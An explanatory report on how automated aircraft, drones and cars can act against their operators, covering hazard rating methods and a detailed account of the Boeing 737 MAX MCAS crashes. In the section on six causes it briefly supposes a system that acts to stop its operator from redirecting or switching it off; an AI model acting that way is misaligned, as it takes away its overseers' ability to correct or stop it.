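# When autonomous aircraft and vehicles act against their operators, and how safety assurance judges the risk

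## What it means for a vehicle to act against its operator, and how engineers rate the risk

Aircraft, drones and cars now do much of their own steering, and occasionally they steer against the wishes of the person responsible for them. That person may be a pilot in the cockpit, a remote pilot on the ground, the owner of a car, or a passenger in a driverless taxi. Safety engineers treat this as a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. They have methods for rating how severe a hazard is and how rare it must be. Engineers developed those methods mainly for parts that break, but little or nothing had broken in several of the best-known accidents with automated vehicles.

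An airliner's nose can drop against the pilot's wishes because the controls are broken or because software is pushing it down. In the first case, the hydraulic lines have burst, so when the pilot pulls back on the control column, there is no pressure to move the tail surfaces. In the second, the pumps, motors and control surfaces all work, but a small vane beside the nose, which measures the angle at which the wings meet the air, gives too high a reading. Software that lowers the nose when that angle grows too steep then moves the tail, as its designers specified. The pilot pulls up, but the false reading persists, and a few seconds later the software pushes the nose down again. Something close to this happened on the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

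A spare hydraulic system might have saved the first aircraft, but a spare copy of the software would not have helped the second, because it would have pushed the nose down in response to the same reading.

A vehicle acts against its operator when it acts against the operator's intent, which may differ from the operator's latest control input. Intent here means what the responsible person has commanded or would command if asked. For a passenger, it is to complete the requested trip safely. The definition includes "if asked" because a passenger in a driverless taxi never gives orders about lanes, yet nobody who books a ride intends to enter a closed road. It also covers a startled pilot who pulls back hard enough to stall the aircraft, which means the wings lose lift. Software that limits the pull overrides the pilot's command but serves the pilot's intent. If it acts on a false reading, the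 same kind of software can also block a command that matches the pilot's intent.

### Six causes

The second airliner is a case of false data. In such cases, the computers calculate correctly from a wrong measurement. The cause may be a stuck vane, a corrupted number, or a compass disturbed by a nearby electrical system. The behaviour stops when the measurement is corrected.

A vehicle may also behave unsafely in a situation its designers did not prepare it for, even when its sensors are accurate and every component works. Engineers call this a performance insufficiency. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose that analysts ask whether each AI component's performance degrades gracefully near the edge of its design conditions or slightly outside them. Some learning methods work like a lookup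 table and have no answer for an input that did not occur in training. Larwood and co-authors concede that checking where the design conditions end is an open research question.

Designers give a vehicle several goals that can conflict, such as keeping its distance, making progress and holding a reserve of battery, and they rank these goals in advance. For example, a drone might turn for home when its battery runs low, while its operator wants it to stay over an injured climber and would accept losing the drone. Both goals are sensible, but the ranking is wrong for this situation. Larwood and colleagues place such conflicts where the decision loops of the human and the machine meet. Each observes, orients, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds, and the operator's intent can conflict with the machine's goals where one loop feeds the other.

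A drone can lose its link, the radio connection through which the remote pilot commands it. It then follows standing instructions to hover, land, or fly home, which may suit the situation badly. Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety*, searched owners' online discussions and found that the "return to home" setting was the most common cause of drones flying off. Impatient users took off before the drone had stored its new home position, so when the link was lost, it headed for an earlier takeoff point, which could be several states away. These discussions are good evidence that such failures happen, but weak evidence of how often.

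Outsiders can interfere with a vehicle by jamming its radio, feeding its receiver false satellite positions, or taking over its command channel. From inside the vehicle, jamming looks like an ordinary lost link and a forged position looks like an ordinary false measurement. But an attacker can try again after a failed attempt and choose the worst moment, which failure statistics do not account for. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, therefore excludes sabotage from the "external events" that manufacturers must consider in the safety analysis described in its *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

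Finally, a system might pursue an aim against its operator, choosing actions because they stop the operator from redirecting it or switching it off. Only this cause involves anything like disobedience. With false data, an unforeseen situation, conflicting goals, a lost link or an intruder, the vehicle carries out a command, rule or calculation on the inputs it has. In those cases, words such as "refused" or "fought" describe how the event felt to the person at the controls.

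Real events often have several causes, which an investigator can help separate by imagining one change at a time. If a correct reading would have ended the behaviour, the data were at fault, and if a working radio would have ended it, the link was at fault. To conclude that a vehicle pursued an aim against its operator, the investigator would need to show that the data were accurate, the link was sound, no intruder was involved, the conditions were familiar, the designers had not built in a competing goal, and the vehicle still worked around each attempt to stop it.

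### What "loss of control" means in different fields

Loss of control generally means that the responsible person or system can no longer keep the vehicle within safe limits. Each field defines the term more narrowly, and these definitions differ.

Aviation investigators use the term "in-flight loss of control" when an aircraft departs from its intended flight path and the crew cannot keep or regain control of it. The category describes the aircraft's motion regardless of cause, so it can include accidents that result from ice on the wings, a disoriented pilot or faulty computer commands. An autopilot that flies stably to the wrong place would normally count as a navigation error instead.

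For drones the typical case is nearly the reverse, in that the aircraft flies well but nobody can command it. Owners call this a fly-away. Afman and colleagues recorded one at Georgia Tech, where a four-rotor drone had signalled a low battery and was landing when its flight controller logged a constant throttle input that the pilot had not made. The drone shot upward, did not respond to the pilot's controls, and drifted about 100 yards before the battery gave out and it fell into an empty field. They also cite a newspaper report of a poll of 774 owners of one popular model, in which nearly a third had experienced a fly-away and 122 never saw their drone again. People who have lost a drone are probably more willing to answer such a poll, and Afman and colleagues knew of no proper statistics.

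A safe outcome can also be different when nobody is on board. The FAA normally puts any airliner failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing in its worst class, but for an aircraft with nobody on board, ending the flight can be the remedy. Afman and his co-authors built a prototype that deliberately brings a drone down. Small motors push blades into the spinning propellers and trim them until the drone sinks even at full throttle, though it can still steer somewhat.

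ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability of the driver or other people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. A fault that almost any driver could handle gets a good controllability rating, even if the car briefly does something nobody wanted.

The broadest meaning comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) describes her theory that every accident is a failure of control, in which someone or something did not enforce a limit on how the system may behave. The controllers include autopilots, pilots, companies and regulators. Each gives commands and receives feedback, and an accident can happen even when every part works as intended.

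Leveson's method of analysis starts from the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, maps who controls what, and then looks for unsafe control actions. These are commands that lead to a hazard in one of four ways. The wheel brakes of an airliner illustrate them:

- The controller does not give the command when the vehicle needs it: no braking after touchdown.
- The controller gives it when it does harm: braking in the middle of a takeoff run.
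- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: braking begins when too little runway is left.
- The command stops too soon or goes on too long: the brakes release while the aircraft is still moving fast.

Analysts then work out how each unsafe command could come about, counting a human controller's false belief as a cause just as they would a broken wire. Stoll applied the method to an uncrewed solar aircraft of the German Aerospace Center and traced unsafe commands to false beliefs its safety pilot might hold about the aircraft. He also reports studies in which the method had the potential to find more causes of hazards than older techniques. Its weakness for a regulator is that it lists what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often, so someone must still decide when an aircraft is safe enough.

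In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control usually means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it.

### Severity and probability in aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Early in the design, engineers list what each function does, ask what happens if it is lost or goes wrong, and rate the effect. The rating then fixes how rare the event must be. The FAA uses five classes:

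| Class | Effect | Most frequent occurrence allowed | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, or distress and possibly injuries on board | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
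| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too stretched to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each limit in the table applies to a "failure condition", such as "the tail moves without a command". Many different faults may produce the same condition, and the limit applies to all of them together. A condition's class depends on its effect, not on whether the law requires the equipment. For instance, no rule requires an airliner to have an autopilot, but a wrong movement by one can still be catastrophic.

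The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition dates from the 1960s, when British officials set standards for the supersonic airliner Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, so system faults should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours. Checking that total across every hazard proved onerous. The officials therefore assumed, without counting, that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the total equally among them to get one in a billion for each. The figure has since spread well beyond Concorde. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

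A limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours is easier to understand when applied to a whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur, on average, 90 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.09 times in the life of the fleet. If such events arrive at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 9 percent. The FAA calls such a failure condition "extremely improbable", which roughly means that engineers do not expect it ever to occur on any aircraft of the type. Because data on component failures are seldom precise, a calculated rate three times the limit can still pass. That would raise the average to 0.27 and the chance of at least one occurrence to about 24 percent.

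Those figures are for one failure condition. If an aircraft type had 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer nine catastrophes on average. The FAA says explicitly that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate. It keeps them because aircraft have proved acceptably safe in service under the full set of rules, of which the probability target is only one part.

Another, older rule is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Engineers must assume that any one part will fail on any flight and show that the aircraft survives, with narrow exceptions for failures that no knowledgeable person would think possible. A catastrophe should therefore take at least two failures, so a design can meet a limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours even when its parts are far less reliable. For example, if a component fails once in a million hours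 and there is a one in 1,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed, both are out of action once in a billion hours.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A shared power supply or sensor makes them dependent, and the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Much of the work in a safety assessment is looking for such connections.

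These calculations don't include a probability of pilot error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate one. A manufacturer that relies on the crew to catch a fault must instead verify that the aircraft gives a warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably act in time. If the reviewers accept this, the analysis assumes the crew will take that action. A mistaken assumption about what pilots notice can therefore lower a fault's severity rating and weaken every requirement that depends on it. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law calling for manufacturers to clearly document failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them, which the FAA implemented in its 2024 revision of its guidance.

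### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Car makers cannot count on trained crews, and a driver may meet a fault in a car park or at full speed on a motorway. Under ISO 26262, engineers therefore rate each hazardous event on three scales:

| Score | Severity of injury | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Practically never | Controllable in general |
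| 1 | Light or moderate | Very rare | At least 99 percent of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Under 1 percent of driving time | At least 90 percent can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | 1 to 10 percent of driving time | Fewer than 90 percent can |
| 4 | (not used) | Over 10 percent of driving time | (not used) |

Engineers rate exposure by how often the car is in a given driving situation, such as on a motorway, regardless of how often the steering goes wrong there.

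The three scores combine into an automotive safety integrity level, from A (lightest) to D (strictest). If no score is zero, adding them gives the same result as the official table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

An electric steering motor that turns the wheel by itself on a motorway could cause fatal injuries (severity 3). Cars spend much of their time on such roads (exposure 4), and few drivers could hold the car in its lane (controllability 3). The total is 10, which gives level D. If the designers weaken the motor so that 99 percent of drivers can overpower it, controllability falls to 1, the total to 8 and the level to B. The fault is no rarer, but the requirement eases because the engineers now count on the driver, much as an aircraft manufacturer counts on the pilot.

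A driverless car has no driver to step in when something fails. Pedestrians and other motorists can still get out of the way, but for most faults engineers will have little basis for assigning anything better than the worst controllability score.

For random faults in electronic hardware, ISO 26262 also gives numerical targets. At level D, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. That is ten times looser than the aircraft limit, and car fleets are far larger. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would together have up to four such failures annually.

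### Design errors, which the numbers do not reach

All of these figures suit things that wear out, crack or short-circuit. Individual parts fail at different times, so engineers can count the failures in service and estimate a rate. A design mistake, however, is present in every vehicle of the type from the first day and causes harm whenever the right circumstances arise. The second airliner's software had a failure rate of zero in the sense that engineers use for a pump, because it never stopped doing what its specification required.

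Regulators define failures and errors separately. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from functioning as intended, and an error as a mistake by people, including one in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures but do not count as failures. The FAA applies its probability figures only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", a phrase from the Concorde standard. Even a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough for the agency if experience indicates that the event can happen.

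Redundancy also fails here. In *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), which records a consultation by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an individual commenter named Syiad Al-Duri explained that a component failure typically affects one item at a time, but a development error can be present in several identical backup systems at once and produce a catastrophic condition without any failure. The calculation with one in a million and one in 1,000 does not apply, because whatever triggers the error in one channel triggers it in the others.

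Testing alone cannot show that a system fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. By a standard statistical rule, after a given number of hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true hourly failure rate is below three divided by that number. To support a claim of one in a billion, a manufacturer would therefore need 3 billion failure-free hours in realistic conditions. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft, flying a combined 3 million hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate them. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems but acknowledges that it may be impossible for complex ones, because nobody can determine all the states the system might enter.

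Engineers instead control how they work. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines development assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that a team has found and corrected its errors. The amount of assurance a function needs depends on its development assurance level, which engineers assign according to the worst condition the function could help to cause: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. Under FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), manufacturers propose and justify the levels. They can sometimes justify a lower level if the design has independent backups. For software, the industry standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At the higher levels, people who did not do the work must check more of it.

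SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers both verification, which establishes that a product meets its requirements, and validation, which establishes that the requirements are the right ones. The software in the second airliner would pass verification, because its requirements called for lowering the nose at a high reading. Only validation could have caught the problem, if someone had asked what the function would do with a false reading and whether a pilot could cope.

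How an assurance level relates to a probability is disputed. EASA held that, for development errors, the safety objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, level A, and proposed to write this into its guidance as a safety objective. Airbus objected that this was brand new and did not accept it. Boeing warned that readers might infer a link between the probability of a failure and the assurance level, and EASA withdrew the text. Boeing was right to worry, because level A describes how much care went into a design, and no one can convert that care into errors per hour. The evidence that the process works is indirect and comes from the good record of airliners developed under it.

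The assurance level also depends on the functional hazard assessment at the start, which sets the severity class that determines the level. If the engineers rate a function too mildly, perhaps because they expect the pilot to step in, every later stage will be less rigorous, and a team can follow the process faithfully without looking where the hazard is. Leveson's criticism applies most strongly here. As Stoll explains, the older techniques assume that a design has no hazards as long as all its components work as intended, and that assumption is in doubt when a vehicle acts against its operator.

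ISO 26262 has the same division. Its integrity levels set hardware targets and govern how carefully a team must specify, review and test. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers performance insufficiencies, where a car has no fault but still cannot handle the road ahead. Small drones often receive much less of this scrutiny. Afman and colleagues report that software validation has accounted for as much as half of development costs in general aviation, and they argue that certifying drones to general aviation's standard would price most civilian ones out of existence.

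### The safety case

Someone has to argue from ratings, test results and process records to reach a judgment about safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe on the streets of one city at speeds up to 35 miles an hour. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, that it stops safely when a sensor fails, and that outsiders cannot take over its controls. Each of these rests on evidence such as test drives, simulations, fault calculations or reviews. A reader who doubts the conclusion can trace the argument back to the evidence that seems too weak.

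A safety case can cover all six causes of a vehicle acting against its operator in one place. It may use a fault calculation for a failed sensor, a security test for an intruder, and an analysis of unsafe control actions for conflicting goals. However, the people who write it usually want the vehicle to go into service, and a weak step can be hard to notice in a long document. Its value therefore depends largely on who reviews it and whether they can refuse approval.

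In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops with industry, government and academia, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. That context includes the surroundings, the assumptions in the reasoning, and the faults and threats that its writers considered. They want the writers to state what the argument does and does not guarantee, and to keep revising it as conditions change. For the imaginary taxi, a new software release, a move onto faster roads or a season of heavy rain would each be a reason to revisit the argument.

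## The Boeing 737 MAX: software that pushed the nose down against its pilots

Airlines began flying the Boeing 737 MAX in May 2017. By March 2019 two had crashed within minutes of takeoff, Lion Air flight 610 into the Java Sea and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 into a field in Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a vane that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, read far too high, and software repeatedly lowered the nose while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing's engineers had foreseen that this software might run when it should not, and had rated the hazard "major", two classes below catastrophic.

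### Why Boeing added the software, and how it worked

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines have a larger fan than those of the third generation and sit in redesigned casings. Early in the design, Boeing found that these changes pushed the nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose in those conditions. Captain Dan Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union, also saw a commercial motive. In testimony reproduced in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), he said that an aircraft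 that felt like the older 737 would spare airlines much of the cost of retraining pilots.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots use the control column to move hinged panels on its rear edge, and they tilt the whole stabiliser to "trim" the aircraft so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The stabiliser tilts through about 17 degrees. A cockpit scale shows its position in units, one per degree, with zero at the nose-down limit.

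The KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how the original version worked:

1. The aircraft had two flight control computers, which took turns at being in charge from one flight to the next. MCAS ran only in the computer in charge, which read the vane on its own side of the nose.
2. MCAS started when the pilots were flying by hand, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed.
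3. It tilted the stabiliser nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle and the speed. In its first activation on Lion Air 610, it ran for about 10 seconds and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units.
4. Once the angle fell far enough, MCAS returned the stabiliser to where it had been.
5. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS would start again if the reading was still high.

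The fifth step made a false reading so dangerous because a stuck or miscalibrated vane does not respond when the nose comes down. MCAS would therefore never reach the fourth step, and each correction by the pilot only started another five-second wait.

Boeing had also removed a safeguard. On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to flip a cutout switch beside the thrust levers. This cut power to the stabiliser's motor, which also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

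### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar fitted a replacement angle-of-attack vane to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. Xtra Aerospace, a workshop in Florida, had repaired the vane a year earlier and recorded satisfactory test results. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the left angle-of-attack reading was about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight.

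That crew survived. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again and flew to Jakarta on manual trim. He told an engineer that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for the column's artificial feel had come on. The NTSB's list of the faults he reported does not include the automatic trimming.

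A message reading "AOA DISAGREE" should have appeared when the two vanes differed by 10 degrees for 10 seconds. In 2017 Boeing had discovered that its display software showed the message only to the roughly one-fifth of airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Boeing judged the omission harmless and scheduled a correction for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the gauge. A working message would have been of limited help to the crew in flight, because its checklist gave them no action to take, but it could have led mechanics to the vane.

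A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning. At 06:22:33 local time the flaps finished retracting and MCAS moved the stabiliser down to 3.8 units. Eight seconds later the captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. Extending the flaps stopped MCAS because it could not run with them out, though nothing in the cockpit would have shown the crew why it stopped. They later retracted the flaps, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of the decision. At 06:25:27 the flaps were fully in and MCAS started again.

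KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations between then and 06:30:38. The captain trimmed back after each one, usually for three to seven seconds, and kept the stabiliser at roughly 4.5 to 6.3 units. Meanwhile the first officer was searching for and then reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the controllers were giving them headings to fly. At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take the controls, and the corrections became shorter:

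| Local time | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Recorded stabiliser position, units | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 5.4 to 3.4, then 3.5 | Not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9, then 3.4 | 65 pounds |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
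| 06:31:53 | Until the recording ended | None | Not given | Not given |

In the first four rows, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. By 06:31:46 he was pulling with about 42 kilograms of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The flight data recorder stopped eight seconds later.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 7 November, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described the repeated nose-down trim that a faulty vane could cause and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

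Ethiopian 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after liftoff, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right vane's. The captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. At the rate recorded in the first activation on Lion Air 610, nine seconds of trim would move the stabiliser about two units.

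Three seconds after MCAS stopped moving the stabiliser, the captain partly reversed the movement with his electric trim switches. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. He fully reversed this second movement, but the shortfall from his first correction remained. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, judging from the flight data, used them. This prevented both MCAS and the pilots' electric trim from moving the stabiliser, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold the aircraft level.

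About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief nose-up trim commands that moved the stabiliser, so the crew had probably restored power to its motor. Five seconds later MCAS ran again, and the nose dropped. Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) puts the accident at 08:44 local time, about six minutes after takeoff.

### How Boeing came to rate the hazard as major

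Boeing's functional hazard assessment covered uncommanded MCAS operation up to the largest movement the software could make. A condition rated major may occur at most once per 100,000 flight hours. In a fleet of 4,800 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, a condition at that limit would occur 144 times a year. That rate is tolerable only if pilots correct the condition almost every time.

The major rating also allowed the system to depend on one vane, which the rule on single failures would have prohibited under a catastrophic rating.

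Boeing told the NTSB that, in assessing flight controls on all its models, it assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column. If the movement continued, they were expected to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with the cutout switches. These assumptions matched FAA guidance. In its flight test guide, the agency accepted that heavy forces would not last because the pilot would act at once to remove them.

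Boeing had evidence that a pilot might react more slowly than assumed. In late 2012, one of its own test pilots failed to recover from uncommanded MCAS activation in a flight simulator. FAA guidance allowed four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser, but he took more than ten and described the result as "catastrophic". One pilot in one session cannot establish how most crews would react, but the session directly tested the assumption behind the rating. Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of having shared the result with the FAA. The programme's chief engineer said he learned of it only in 2020, while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff.

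The simulator tests behind the rating also left out most of what a faulty vane does. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would command, then watched how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. Boeing said it was studying the response to unwanted MCAS operation whatever the cause, which is a reasonable way to begin a functional hazard assessment. But a faulty vane also set off the stick shaker and, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate speed and altitude, warnings that those readings disagreed. All of this began before MCAS had moved anything, and it gave a crew reason to turn to the airspeed checklist, as the Lion Air crew did.

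Repeated MCAS activations escaped scrutiny for a similar reason. According to KNKT, the five-second reset was based on the assumption that pilots would trim fully back to neutral each time. FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS* describes the expected response as pulling on the column to hold the nose up, then trimming until the force was gone. If pilots did this, each activation would start from a balanced aircraft and be no worse than the first. If they trimmed only part of the way back, the shortfalls would add up. Suppose that MCAS moves the stabiliser 2 units nose-down and the pilot restores 1. After four rounds the stabiliser is 4 units further nose-down, although no single movement exceeded the one that pilots had handled in the simulator.

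In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. According to *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a press account of the KNKT report reposted on a pilots' forum, the largest stabiliser movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A forum repost is a weak source, but the movement of 2.3 units recorded on Lion Air 610 is close to the higher figure. Boeing had pilots try the new version in a motion simulator and kept the major rating. According to the same press account, Boeing did not update the safety assessment for the FAA in time, so the agency could not reassess the change.

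According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, a later audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's own engineers did most of the work of showing that the MAX met the rules, and that they did not reveal critical details to the FAA.

### The FAA's forecast between the crashes

After Lion Air 610, the FAA had to decide whether the MAX could keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In outline, engineers estimate how many times a fault will occur over a fleet's remaining life and multiply that number by the chance that each occurrence causes a fatal accident.

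*FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (Marco Eagle, 2019) reports that the FAA expected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about one every three years, if the fault was not corrected. The record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing dates this estimate to 3 December 2018.

The forecast depended heavily on pilots. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the FAA had concluded that 99% of crews could follow the emergency directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If the other 1% account for the 15.4 forecast accidents, the fault would have to occur about 1,540 times, or 34 times a year.

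Experience gave little support for assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. Two Lion Air crews had encountered the fault on successive days, and one of them had crashed. Neither had seen the directive, so the FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better, but it could only guess how much better. If 10 crews in 100 failed instead of 1, the same number of faults would cause ten times as many accidents, or 154.

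The FAA let the MAX keep flying. Aerospace America reports that the agency relied on the emergency directive to deal with the danger in the meantime. In late November, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software changes might take about six weeks. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended the agency's decision before Congress. DeFazio replied that he knew of no other certified airliner with such a forecast of fatal accidents, and that comparable analyses had predicted 10 or fewer.

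The Ethiopian crash came 97 days after the estimate. At an average of 15.4 accidents in 45 years, the chance of at least one in 97 days is about 9 percent. The forecast for those 97 days would have been even lower, because airlines had only a small fraction of the eventual 4,800 aircraft and their pilots had the directive. One accident cannot prove a probability wrong, but this one gave strong reason to doubt the assumption about crews.

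FAA engineers also estimated a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days, or about 1.75 accidents a year, five times the average in the December forecast. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*, which covers an inspector general's review, says officials did not act on the estimate because it lacked detailed flight data and had not gone through management review. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, later than any other major regulator. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* interprets the same review as evidence that the agency was waiting for better data and had not overridden its staff. In both accounts, the FAA wanted stronger evidence to ground the aircraft than it had needed to keep it flying.

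Congress later ordered the National Academies of Sciences to examine the method. An Academies panel made 13 recommendations for improving it, but the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 assessment with the panel (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*).

### How the investigators divided responsibility

KNKT attributed the Lion Air 610 crash to shortcomings in design and certification combined with poor maintenance and pilot errors, as Creedy (2019) summarises in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The committee's investigators said that MCAS relied too much on one sensor. They also said that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the faults on earlier flights, and they found 31 pages missing from its October maintenance logs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's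 Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report on flight 302, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), named MCAS activation alone as the probable cause, as Flightradar24 notes. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, both published separate comments, a very unusual step. The NTSB (2022) published its comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the report. It objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, argued in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have explored more fully why the crew did not take effective action.

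This objection need not shift blame from Boeing. The NTSB itself had concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assessment did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots. If investigators ask why the Ethiopian crew trimmed only partly at first, and why the crew apparently restored power to the motor, they could find out what was wrong with the directive the crew had received. If they stop at MCAS, they learn less about whether any crew could have carried out the emergency procedure reliably.

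Staff of the Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing and the FAA, citing technical flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots and poor management. They criticised Boeing for drawing attention to the pilots after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the regulations. The staff answered that if a compliant aircraft type could crash twice in five months, the regulations were defective.

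At the meeting with American Airlines pilots, a Boeing official rejected the description of MCAS as vulnerable to a single failure, saying that "the function and the trained pilot" formed one system. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, similarly told committee staff that the discoveries after Lion Air had not alarmed him, because the cockpit's design assumed that pilots would intervene. This argument has a serious weakness, because an engineer who counts the pilot as a backup has to show that the backup works, and Boeing had not told these pilots about MCAS.

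The evidence supports KNKT's broader account for Lion Air, where a better repair or grounding the aircraft could have prevented the accident, but it does not show that the causes mattered equally. A correct reading from the left vane, or a design that compared the two vanes, would have kept MCAS from running on either accident flight. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight survived the fault, but they needed several MCAS activations to recognise it.

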